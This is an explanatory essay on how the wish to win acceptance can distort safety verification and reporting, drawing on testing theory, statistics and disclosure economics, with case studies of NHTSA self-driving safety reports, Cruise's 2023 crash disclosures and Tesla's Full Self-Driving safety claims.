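# When verification is pursued to win adoption rather than to find failures

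## Verifying to persuade and verifying to find failures

Verification is checking whether a system has the properties someone claims for it. It includes testing, evaluation, auditing and mathematical proof. Assurance is the evidence and argument a developer offers others to show that the system is acceptably safe. A company that drives a prototype car round a closed track to see whether it brakes in time is verifying the car. When the company puts the results in a document for a regulator, it is offering assurance.

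The same tests can serve two aims. Engineers test to find faults, so that they can fix them or hold the product back. Companies also test to win over customers, regulators and the public, and officials encourage this. Some officials have presented safety reports on self-driving cars as a way to build public acceptance, and governments promote AI assurance partly to speed adoption. Acceptance-seeking verification is done mainly to persuade an audience to approve, buy or tolerate a system. Adversarial verification is done by someone who is assigned to find failures or rewarded for finding them, and who can report them.

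It is reasonable for developers to want acceptance, because a safe machine that nobody uses protects nobody. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) argue in *Assurance 2.0* that rigorous assurance can help innovation when it begins early in a design. But a developer who needs to persuade has a reason to favor demonstrable properties, which can be measured and shown to an audience at reasonable cost, even where properties that are harder to show matter more to safety. Software testers, philosophers of statistics and economists have each worked on part of this problem, mostly without reference to one another.

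### How the tester's aim changes the test

Glenford Myers's 1979 textbook *The Art of Software Testing* opened with psychology, and the third edition (Myers, Badgett and Sandler, 2012) keeps his argument. Myers, Badgett and Sandler write that most programmers think of testing as showing that a program works or that it contains no errors. They call these definitions "upside down" and instead define testing as running a program with the intent of finding errors. People steer toward the goal they have, so testers who want to show that a program is sound tend, without noticing, to pick inputs that are unlikely to make it fail.

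Their running example is a program that reads three whole numbers as the sides of a triangle and reports whether three, two or none of the sides are equal. A tester hoping for a clean result might enter 5, 5, 5 and then 3, 4, 5, while one trying to break the program would try 1, 2, 3, which cannot form a triangle, then three zeros, a negative length, and a letter in place of a number. The book lists fourteen points that a good set of tests should cover, and in the writers' experience highly qualified professionals cover an average of 7.8.

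The choice of inputs matters so much because nobody can try them all. Myers and colleagues describe a program of ten to twenty statements with one loop that can repeat up to twenty times. It has about 100 trillion distinct paths, and a tester who checked one every five minutes would need about a billion years. Any real set of tests is a tiny sample, and the aim of the person choosing it can affect which inputs it includes.

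Myers went as far as calling a test successful when it finds an error, and in most cases unsuccessful when it does not. Lecture notes on testing from Old Dominion University call this "a bit silly" once many tests have run without failure, and list gaining confidence among the reasons to test. The objection is fair, and Myers and colleagues partly concede it. They accept that testing should eventually give some confidence in a program, but add that the best way to gain it is to try to refute the claim that the program is perfect. A passing test can therefore justify some confidence, and how much depends on how likely the test was to fail if the program had a fault.

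The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo makes that idea precise in *Severe Testing* (2025), where she sets two conditions for data to warrant a hypothesis. The data must agree with the hypothesis, and the hypothesis would very probably have done worse on the test if it were false. That probability is the severity of the test.

Two clean records can provide very different amounts of evidence. Suppose a company claims that its car mishandles fewer than 5% of difficult junctions, and reports 100 junctions without a mistake.

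- If all 100 junctions were difficult, a car that broke the claim would have had at most a 0.6% chance of a clean record (0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times). The test would almost certainly have exposed it.
- If all 100 were easy, and even a poor car errs at only one easy junction in 10,000, the poor car would have had a 99% chance of the same clean record. The test had about one chance in a hundred of exposing it.

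The headline, "100 junctions, no mistakes", is identical and true in both cases.

A test's severity depends on the test and its circumstances, not on the tester's motives. Mayo notes that having "sincerely" tried to find flaws is not enough. A salesman who runs a hard test may show more than an honest engineer who runs a poor one. Motives are also hard to observe, but an outsider who knows how a company ran a test can often judge whether a bad system would have failed it.

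Many Bayesian statisticians reject Mayo's account. They treat evidence as whatever changes the probabilities of rival hypotheses, and deny that severity should matter when judging data already in hand. Both views lead to the same conclusion about the junctions. Bloomfield and Rushby, who work with Bayesian probabilities, ask that evidence discriminate between a claim and its negation, and they recommend comparing how likely the evidence is under each. A clean record at easy junctions is almost equally likely from a good car and a poor one, so by their measure, too, it provides almost no evidence that the car is good.

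### What the developer works on

Myers wrote about testers whose own goals influence their work. Economists have studied how people's work changes when someone else pays them for results. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills that standard tests cover. The opponents' argument assumes only that a job has several parts and that whoever pays for it can measure just some of them, so it applies even when teachers are hardworking and honest.

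An invented example shows the mechanism. A developer has 10 units of effort to divide between a visible property A, such as a score on a public test, and a hidden property B, such as behaviour in rare emergencies. Returns diminish, so each property improves with the square root of the effort spent on it. The developer chooses eA and eB, which add up to 10, to maximise

wA√eA + wB√eB

where the weights wA and wB stand for how much its audience rewards each property. At the best split the last scrap of effort must earn the same on either side, because otherwise the developer would move it across. That condition is wA/√eA = wB/√eB, which rearranges to eA/eB = (wA/wB)². Suppose the audience sees A clearly and B hardly at all, so that the weights are 3 and 1. The ratio of efforts is then 9 to 1, and the developer spends 9 units on A and 1 on B. Suppose that for society B matters twice as much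 as A, with weights of 1 and 2. The best split for society is 2 and 8.

| Effort on A and B | Payoff to the developer (weights 3 and 1) | Value to society (weights 1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 and 5 | 8.9 | 6.7 |
| 2 and 8 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

Society loses about 30% of the value it could have had, even though the developer has told no lies. A really is excellent, and every figure the developer publishes about it may be correct. The square roots also make effort proportional to the square of each weight, so a threefold difference in reward becomes a ninefold difference in effort.

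Holmstrom and Milgrom's own model gives a harsher result. In it, a homeowner can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail, and effort on one task is a perfect substitute for effort on the other. Even a small bonus for finishing on time then leads the contractor to put all their effort into punctuality. If the unmeasured part of the job is essential, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the reward should be for any other task that competes with it for attention. In the example of the invented developer, if the audience cut its reward for A from 3 to 1, the split would move to 5 and 5 and the value to society would rise from 5.0 to 6.7, even though B would be no easier to measure.

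The argument depends on the two tasks competing for effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when work on the measured task makes the other task easier, the case for rewarding the measured one is stronger. Better sensors might improve both a car's score on a standard test and its conduct in an emergency that no standard test includes. A critic who points to a developer's focus on a visible number therefore still has to show that this focus took effort away from something that mattered.

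Another remedy in the model, besides weaker rewards, is to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. Similarly, Myers and colleagues advise a programming organisation, on practical grounds, not to test its own programs. Its managers answer for dates and costs, which are easy to measure, while reliability is extremely difficult to quantify, so the organisation may see thorough testing as a threat to its schedule.

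### What it reports, and when it stops

A developer that divides its effort well can still mislead by choosing which results to publish. For example, a developer might take five equally noisy measures of a product's quality, with independent errors that follow the usual bell curve. Each measure is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest of the five is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the truth, where a standard deviation is the typical size of the error in a single measure. The chance that at least one of the five overstates the product's quality by a full standard deviation or more is 58%. A developer that publishes only its best result will therefore usually exaggerate, even if it measured everything competently and reported the number accurately. If it published the average of all five instead, the typical error would fall to 0.45 standard deviations and would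 be as likely to be too high as too low.

Mayo calls such practices biasing selection effects, meaning ways of choosing data, hypotheses or test criteria that weaken a test's severity or make it impossible to assess. Readers could correct for the choice if they knew how many measures there were. They would subtract 0.56 of a standard deviation for the better of two measures, 1.16 for the best of five and 1.54 for the best of ten. But a flattering figure reported alone leaves out the number of measures.

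Deciding when to stop testing is a choice of the same kind. For example, again with invented figures, a system might be so erratic that it has a 30% chance of passing a given safety test on any attempt. A developer that runs the test once will probably see a failure. A developer that makes a small change after each failure and tries again, up to five attempts in total, has an 83% chance of getting a pass even if none of the changes helps. If it stops there and reports only the pass, readers will think far too highly of the system. Each step can look like ordinary engineering, because developers should fix faults and test again. The practice is recognizable because the developer tests again only after a failure.

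Statisticians disagree about whether a plan to keep testing until the results look good changes what those results show. Mayo holds that it does. The Bayesian writers she criticises hold that once the data are in, the plan is irrelevant to the evidence. Their position assumes that the reader has all the data, and nobody in the dispute defends reporting only the fifth of five attempts.

In some industries, technical standards can set how much assurance work a given level of risk requires. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, cite ISO 26262 for electronic systems in cars and DO-178C for aircraft software. They found no such standard for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, so the developers of those models decide for themselves how much assurance work is enough.

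### Why a sceptical audience might force the truth out

The discussion so far has assumed an audience that accepts what it is told. Two papers from 1981 assume a suspicious one, and they make the best case that a wish to persuade does little harm. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling closed boxes that hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The law forbids lying, but the seller may keep quiet or be vague. If the seller promises at least six apples on the label, a thoughtful buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller states the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data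 about his product and may conceal any of them but falsify none. In equilibrium he conceals nothing that would change the buyer's decision.

In a hypothetical example, four firms sell products with qualities of 90, 70, 50 and 30. Each firm knows its own product's quality, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

1. If all four stay silent, buyers cannot tell them apart and pay the average, 60. The firm with 90 does better by publishing its result, and it does.
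2. Buyers now know that the silent firms are the other three, whose average is 50. The firm with 70 publishes.
3. The average among the silent falls to 40, so the firm with 50 publishes.
4. Only one firm is left. Buyers know that silence means 30, and it gains nothing by staying quiet.

Economists call this unravelling. Firms disclose their results because they want to persuade buyers, and each publishes to avoid being mistaken for a worse firm. They will probably also seek out severe tests, because a sceptical buyer won't pay extra for a product that has passed a test any product would pass. If audiences behaved this way, the distortions in reporting would largely correct themselves.

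But lecture slides from Duke University (2025) list two conditions for this result. The first is that the firm always has the information and the market knows that it does. The second is that disclosure costs nothing. Suppose that publishing a result costs each of the four firms 12. The firms with 90 and 70 still publish. The firm with 50 would keep only 38 if it published but can get 40 by staying in the silent pair, so it stays silent and the unravelling stops halfway.

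Ignorance about what firms know does more damage. Suppose there are eight firms, two each at quality 90, 70, 50 and 30. One of each pair has tested its product and the other has not, and buyers cannot tell which. The four untested firms have nothing to publish. Of the four that have tested, those with 90 and 70 publish and those with 50 and 30 keep quiet. The average quality of the six silent firms is 53, so a firm that knows its product rates 30 sells it as a 53. In *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, the accounting scholar Dye identifies the key assumption that this example drops, which is that buyers know when sellers are withholding information. That assumption is hard to meet for a new technology, because an outsider who reads that a company tested its model for one danger seldom knows whether it also tested for another.

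Claims must also be checkable. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world, a claim that can't be checked because nobody can say exactly what would make it false. Where quality is too costly to describe or verify, he thinks a warranty can replace a statement. A car buyer may be unable to judge workmanship but can see whether the car breaks down, and a maker that refuses to cover breakdowns reveals that its cars are poorly made. Warranties work less well where harm is rare, slow to appear, or larger than the maker could pay for.

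Milgrom himself considered a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N pieces of data. There is an equilibrium in which the salesman always shows the k most favourable. For example, a fact sheet with room for three numbers will tend to carry the best three. The buyer expects this and discounts accordingly, so nobody is fooled, but the unfavourable data stay hidden.

The unravelling argument also needs an audience that reads silence as bad news, and experiments suggest that many people do not. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple version of the game in a laboratory. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. The senders predicted the receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and they withheld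 information because it worked. *Failure of Unravelling Theory?* (2021), a field experiment with 12,301 job applications that differed in what they disclosed about the applicant's class of degree, did not support the theory either. Brendel, reviewing such studies, attributes much of the failure to buyers who systematically fail to read silence as a sign of poor quality, especially in complex markets, while sellers mostly behave as the theory predicts. The repeated feedback that helped receivers in the laboratory is scarce when the failures are rare accidents.

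Silence can be prudent when a firm does not know what its audience wants, which the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) treats as a further exception. For example, a high score on a test of hacking skill might please an AI developer's customers but alarm its regulator.

The disclosure result concerns information a firm already has. A firm can also shape what it will learn by choosing the test, so even a completely honest firm can sway a perfectly sceptical audience. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation but must report its full outcome, and the judge knows exactly how he designed it. His best design implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants,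 that is 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so she convicts all 60.

The judge decides 70 cases correctly: those of the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 whom the investigation cleared. With no investigation, she would have acquitted everybody and also been right in 70 cases. The investigation produced twice as many convictions as a fully revealing one would have, but did not make her more accurate. If the prosecutor is a developer and the judge a regulator, the result is a test that every safe product passes, along with many unsafe ones. Being sceptical when the prosecutor stays silent would not help the judge, because he chose the design before he had learned anything he could conceal. She would have done better if someone else had chosen the investigation.

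### Telling persuasion from its rivals

According to the thesis that seeking acceptance distorts verification, any developer that publishes a great deal about A and little about B gave B less attention because its audience could see and reward A. Two other explanations predict much the same publications.

One explanation is that B is hard to measure. Barrett and colleagues illustrate how hard this can be for safety. They took a small fragment of an argument that an AI model would not help cyber attackers, with seven components, and calculated that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each. They doubt that anyone could reach such levels for judgements about uncertain future events. A developer that talks about something easier to measure may only be doing what it can. This explanation overlaps with the thesis, because the distortion in the multitask model arises from this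 difference in measurability. The two differ on whether effort follows the reward. If difficulty is the only cause, researchers with nothing to sell will neglect B as well, and the developer will take up a decent measure of B when one appears and publish whatever it finds. Evidence that the developer has been measuring B privately all along, or drops a measure soon after the results become unfavourable, would support the thesis.

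The other rival explanation is legitimate secrecy. Full details of how a model helped with a cyber attack could help another attacker, and crash records may contain private information. A developer with only such reasons should withhold flattering details as readily as damaging ones, and should be willing to let a trusted outsider examine them in confidence. Secrecy becomes a less convincing explanation if the developer publishes only the flattering parts of a sensitive record, or turns away examiners who have offered to keep it confidential.

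Evidence supports the thesis when the omitted results tend to be unfavorable, when a bad system would have passed the published tests, or when a claim weakens after outsiders repeat the analysis with more complete data. Evidence counts against the thesis when a developer names its measures in advance and keeps to them, publishes results that hurt it, or makes a claim that holds up when examined by someone who has access to the data and is free to reject the claim. A claim that holds up counts against the thesis even if the developer's motive was plainly commercial.

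Such a check is also limited by what the auditor is allowed to see. In the worked example, an auditor would confirm every figure the developer had published about A, but could discover that B had received one unit of effort in ten only with permission to look at material the developer had not chosen to show.

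## Voluntary safety reports on self-driving cars, and the Cruise crash of 2023

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) runs the two US federal programs through which companies disclose information about the safety of self-driving cars. Since 2017 it has invited companies to publish reports on their own approach to safety, partly to win public acceptance. Since 2021 it has also ordered them to report crashes, so that its staff can look for defects. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise lost its permit to run driverless cars in California, after telling regulators only part of what one of its cars had done to a pedestrian. The inquiry that followed documented in unusual detail how a wish to persuade can affect what a company discloses.

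### Twelve elements and no pass mark

The voluntary reports originated in NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, guidance on systems that do all the driving for at least part of a journey without a person having to watch the road. It lists 12 "safety elements" and encourages each company to publish a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment explaining how it deals with them. Three elements concern the design process: system safety, validation methods and cybersecurity. Three concern the driving: the conditions the system is built for, how it detects and responds to objects and events, and what it falls back on when something goes wrong. Three concern crashes: the protection of people in and around the car, the car's behaviour afterwards, and data recording. The other three are the interface with humans, consumer education, and compliance with traffic law.

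It is hard to see how a company could fail. For each element, officials ask the company to acknowledge either that it considered the element during development or that the element does not apply. They ask for "concise information" and do not approve or reject the result, and a company can test or deploy its cars without publishing anything. NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template* works through one element, crashworthiness, for a fictitious car, and suggests a "summary of benchmarks for testing" but sets no benchmark. A company with a dangerous car could write such a document about as easily as a company with a safe one, so by Mayo's standard merely producing a self-assessment is a test with almost no severity.

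NHTSA officials have been open about the purpose of the self-assessments. In one of the agency's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, which US agencies file to justify asking for information, they write that a self-assessment should demonstrate that a company is considering safety, working with the government, helping the industry set its own norms, and "building public trust, acceptance, and confidence". They add that the documents let companies "showcase" their approach without revealing trade secrets, and that each company has chosen the layout and wording that suit its own goals.

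According to the same statement, states that require a permit for testing or deployment do read a company's self-assessment before deciding whether to issue one.

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, published the first self-assessment in October 2017. It included figures on the company's activity, such as more than 3.5 million miles driven on public roads, and listed the driving skills Waymo tested, 28 from a federal list and 19 of its own. But it gave no pass rates for those skills and described the car's safeguards in words and diagrams, so readers could learn very little about how often the car failed.

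That report prompted the best-known criticism of the scheme. John Simpson, a campaigner quoted in Consumer Watchdog's *Companies’ Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments*, thought it read "more like a marketing brochure than a detailed safety assessment". He was harsher on the companies that had published nothing. Waymo was still the only company to have published a report, although 49 held permits to test in California. The unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom predicted did not happen, probably because few of these companies had paying passengers to lose and no federal official could penalise them for staying silent.

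More companies published self-assessments later. NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* index now lists 26 companies, plus nine more whose links no longer work, and carries a notice that a listing is not a federal endorsement. NHTSA used to expect 20 self-assessments a year and now expects four. It estimates that each takes 600 hours, which comes to about $71,000 in labour, so the expense is unlikely to deter a car maker.

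In October 2018, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety made a similar complaint, which Streetsblog USA reported. It said companies were releasing "glossy marketing brochures" instead of information that would let the public judge how safely their cars performed. The group also wanted the public to accept self-driving cars, because it believed they could save many lives, and it feared that a suspicious public would reject them. It therefore objected to the documents' contents more than to their purpose.

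NHTSA had a serious case for leaving the contents of the reports open. In 2017 companies were building very different systems, and NHTSA argued that there was no single standard for measuring how they handled each safety element. An early pass mark might have locked in the wrong measure and, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, drawn effort away from work it didn't measure. NHTSA also kept its power to investigate defects and order recalls. Its deputy head, Heidi King, promised that the government "will not hesitate to act" on unsafe cars, and a car makers' association praised the approach for encouraging innovation.

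The technology's immaturity better explains why NHTSA set no pass mark than why officials didn't ask for results. Companies can report crashes whatever sensors their cars carry, and they can count miles without revealing how their software works. Four years later, when the technology was still changing fast, NHTSA made crash reports compulsory, but not mileage reports.

### The duty to report crashes

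On 29 June 2021 NHTSA issued *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) to named manufacturers and operators. It has amended the order three times. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue that April. It covers self-driving systems and "Level 2" driver assistance, which can steer and control speed at the same time while a human driver stays responsible.

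| What happened | Self-driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an air bag opened, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A tow truck removed a vehicle | Report within 5 days | No report on this ground alone |
| Property damage probably above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
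| Lesser damage, where the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

A crash counts if the system was on at any time during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it began. Without that rule, a company could leave out a crash in which the software returned control to the driver a second before impact. A car that contributes to a collision between two other road users counts as involved, even if it touches neither. A company's duty to report begins when it hears of a crash from any source, including a news story, whether or not it has verified the facts.

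Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three answers secret as confidential business information: the version of the automation system, whether the car was inside the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. Tesla has done so extensively. NHTSA still sees the answers, but if all three are kept secret, outsiders can tell little about why a crash happened or whether a newer version of the software does better. NHTSA treats the rest of the form as public. A company that fails to report fully or truthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, up to a total of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

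The order does not require companies to report miles driven, so its crash counts alone don't show whose cars crash more often. Suppose operator X's cars crash 20 times in 10 million miles and operator Y's crash five times in one million. X reports four times as many crashes, but Y's crash rate is two and a half times as high, at five per million miles against two. Anyone comparing companies must get the mileage elsewhere, usually from the companies themselves, as with Waymo.

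The omission fits NHTSA's stated purpose for the order, which is to find possible defects and identify crashes that deserve a closer look. A single crash can reveal a defect, whatever the mileage. NHTSA acknowledges that the data also contain errors because, under earlier versions of the order, some companies reported self-driving systems as driver assistance and the reverse. It is working with those companies to correct the records.

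### Cruise's public case for its cars

General Motors bought Cruise in 2016 and owned about 79% of it. Cruise began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021, started charging for them in June 2022, and by 2023 was preparing to expand there and in other cities. It had to win over the state officials who issued permits, a city government that objected to expansion, and residents who had watched its cars block streets.

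In April 2023 Cruise reported that over its first million driverless miles, its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in a comparable setting, and 92% fewer collisions in which its car was the main contributor. In July it bought full-page newspaper advertisements under the headline "Humans are terrible drivers". The 92% figure was more striking, but it was also easier to achieve because it excluded any crash that was mainly someone else's fault, however badly the Cruise car behaved once the crash had begun.

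That September, less than four weeks before the crash, two academics, William Widen and Philip Koopman, attacked this style of persuasion in *Federal Action Is Needed to Maintain Trust in Automated Vehicle Technology*, published by JURIST. Without naming a company, they objected to claims that automated vehicles were already saving lives, and to an advertisement that pictured a robotaxi and blamed human drivers for the national road death toll. They contrasted such claims with recent events in San Francisco, where one self-driving car had got stuck in wet cement and another had collided with a fire engine. They argued that loudly insisting on being trustworthy does not create trust.

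### The technical failure

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk at 5th and Market Streets in San Francisco. She had stepped out against a red light. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause and published a summary. The car had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and Exponent attributed the first impact to the Nissan throwing her into the car's path. The software then misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact. The car was designed to pull over after a side impact, but it should have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. A mapping error contributed, because the car did not recognise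 that it was already in the outermost lane. Cruise changed the software and filed a recall in November.

The voluntary guidance includes behaviour after a crash among its 12 elements and suggests that companies consider actions such as "moving the vehicle to a safe position off the roadway". A company could accurately have described Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre in a self-assessment as a response to that suggestion. Finding the flaw required testing what the car would do with a person trapped beneath it. The 92% measure would not have revealed the flaw either, because the police judged the Nissan's driver "most at fault".

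### What Cruise told and showed

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told regulators. Its lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, and published it (Cruise, 2024).

Cruise had reason to object to the first news stories, which blamed its car alone. A fire department statement did not mention the Nissan either. Executives already had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman first. One wrote that they were "under siege", and overnight meetings turned almost entirely to correcting the story. Shortly after midnight, the press team drafted a statement for reporters saying that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. This was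 wrong, but the lawyers found that the team did not know it yet.

At 3:45 a.m. an engineering director, Matthew Wood, posted a message about the car's second movement to the company's emergency channel. At 6:28 a.m. staff received a 45-second, nine-camera video showing the dragging. More than 100 employees, including some of those who would brief officials that day, knew about the dragging before the meetings.

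| Audience | Video | Did Cruise staff mention the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | A clip that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman | No |
| Mayor's office | The full video, with connection trouble | No |
| NHTSA | The full video, but it kept freezing and at one point the presenter paused it after the impact and did not resume | No |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Probably the full video, with connection trouble; DMV officials deny seeing the dragging | No |
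| City police, fire and transport agencies | The full video, without trouble | Yes, according to Cruise employees |

The NHTSA meeting is the best documented. Officials had emailed beforehand to ask about the car's movements "following impact". While preparing, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team drafted answers in case anyone asked about it. They planned to play the video without explaining it. Because the connection failed, the officials didn't see the dragging and so didn't ask about it. Nobody from Cruise raised it, and Cruise staff afterwards marked the subject "[Not discussed]" in their notes. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon.

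Cruise had further chances to disclose the dragging in its written reports. The crash-reporting order at the time required a first report within a day and an update within ten days, with a description of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise left the drafting to a paralegal who did not know about the dragging. His first report, which his superiors had to approve, omitted it. The ten-day report said there were no updates, and no lawyer reviewed it. Cruise included the dragging only in a third report on 3 November, after General Motors had pressed for it.

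One Cruise lawyer explained the omission in a draft answer for staff, writing that the reports were meant to notify NHTSA of a crash and that the agency already had the video. Quinn Emanuel found this hard to reconcile with the plain wording of the requirement.

The company was more selective with the press, never showing journalists the full video or correcting its first account. According to Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024), a spokesman wrote to a colleague that "we have no obligation to share anything with the press."

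### Deceit, muddle or a narrow aim

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, weak coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to officials and a misunderstanding of a regulated company's obligations to them. The firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview the officials who said Cruise had misled them. But it had unlimited access to staff and documents, and it published messages that embarrassed its clients.

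Several facts support its view. A company trying to hide the dragging would probably not have discussed it with the police and fire departments, or sent NHTSA the full video within hours. Other facts fit less well. Employees told the lawyers, partly at second hand, that a colleague had come out of the DMV meeting relieved, saying something like "we dodged a bullet". When the DMV later asked for the video from all nine cameras, Cruise showed footage from six at a meeting, without the angles that best showed the impact and the pull-over. Officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second video that day.

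Difficulty of measurement and privacy, the usual rival explanations, do not account for Cruise's silence about the dragging. The company had the dragging on video, so it was not hard to measure. Privacy was a decent reason to keep footage of a badly injured woman from the press, and Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly gave that reason, but it did not justify leaving out a sentence saying that the car had moved. Cruise was also willing to show journalists the moment when the Nissan struck her, which was distressing too but helped the company's case.

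The record fits a milder form of the persuasion thesis, in which omissions can favour a company without anyone planning to deceive. Cruise staff set out to prove that a human driver had caused the crash, and they were right. That aim determined which clip they cut for the press and what they thought a briefing had to cover. Myers and colleagues describe a similar effect in testers, who drift toward inputs that suit their goal.

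Outsiders caught the omission because they had powers that readers of a self-assessment lack. NHTSA staff watched the full video, and on 16 October the agency opened an investigation into four incidents involving pedestrians, two of which it knew of only from social media. The DMV said it had learned about the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company soon stopped operating its cars nationwide.

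### Penalties and the end of the robotaxis

The fines were small. In June 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500 for withholding information about the crash. In September NHTSA fined it $1.5 million for the incomplete crash reports and required it to submit a plan for complying with the order. In November the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a further $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement. The admission is more damaging to Cruise than Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent, but the two do not directly conflict, because Cruise's summary applies that finding to the spoken briefings of 3 October, while the criminal case rested on a written report.

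The penalties total about $2.1 million. General Motors had put more than $10 billion into Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi business. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was not the only cause of that decision. But losing the permit did far more damage to Cruise than any fine. Vogt and much of the senior leadership had left within three months of the crash. Cruise described its licence to operate as something regulators and communities grant.

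### The rules in late 2026

NHTSA has since relaxed the reporting duty. The 2025 amendment gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes, ended the ten-day update, and exempted some minor crashes from reporting. Companies must still send an update if they learn something materially new about certain items, including the narrative. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, from the law firm Sidley, says the amendment "significantly eases" some of the obligations. NHTSA estimates that the yearly paperwork will fall from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

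A second set of NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* gives the agency's reasons. Staff often did not follow up a report for several days, so a one-day deadline forced companies to keep people on call for little benefit. Officials add that most companies contact NHTSA directly after a noteworthy crash. The first reason is sound. The second is weaker, because Cruise emailed NHTSA the morning after the crash and met officials within hours, but left out the dragging. Regulators can learn of a crash through informal contact, but they need a full and truthful narrative to know what the car did.

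New standards are planned but not yet in force. A rule listed in the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda would identify "behavioral competencies" for self-driving cars and objective, practicable and repeatable tests for them. It would also identify metrics to predict and track safety. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish the standards within the current presidential term, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July. He said a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its car complies. In September the US Department of Transportation's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, promised the first federal standards for automated driving competence.

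Such tests would be much better than a document that no car can fail, but they would also give developers a fixed target. If a test for behaviour after a crash uses only the collisions that companies already test for, a car with Cruise's fault could pass it.

No federal rule yet requires a company to submit a safety case, a structured argument that its system is safe enough. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would require manufacturers to develop one and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. The bill would also create a national repository for crash and mileage reports, according to PolicySoup's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). This would supply the missing mileage figures needed to calculate crash rates. House members advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February, Briceno (2026)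 reported in *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. In June, Congress Docket's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) still showed that vote as the last action.

The draft that a House committee discussed in January would let manufacturers certify their own safety cases. Smart Cities Dive reported that the draft would also bar states from regulating any self-driving vehicle with a safety case on file at NHTSA, although states might keep some rules for vehicles already in use. A state agency took Cruise's cars off the road after the crash. Whether a state could do so again would depend on the final wording of the exception for vehicles already in use.

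## Tesla's safety figures for Full Self-Driving

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that Tesla sells to car owners for a monthly fee. It can steer, brake, change lanes and turn at junctions, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and remains responsible. Tesla's executives have told investors that it makes driving up to ten times safer. They based that figure on a comparison of Tesla's own crash records, which outsiders cannot examine, with public federal statistics. Outsiders could check only the federal half of the calculation, and they found a large error in it.

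Reuters traced the claim in an investigation published in May 2026. Tesla's chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, said on an earnings call in July 2025 that "a car on FSD being 10x safer" would drive sales. Board chair Robyn Denholm repeated the claim that November, at the meeting where shareholders approved a pay package worth up to $1 trillion for chief executive Elon Musk. At the same meeting, Musk showed a chart with a newer figure, "85% less crashes", and said Tesla would let drivers text at the wheel within a month or two. Tesla had not done so six months later.

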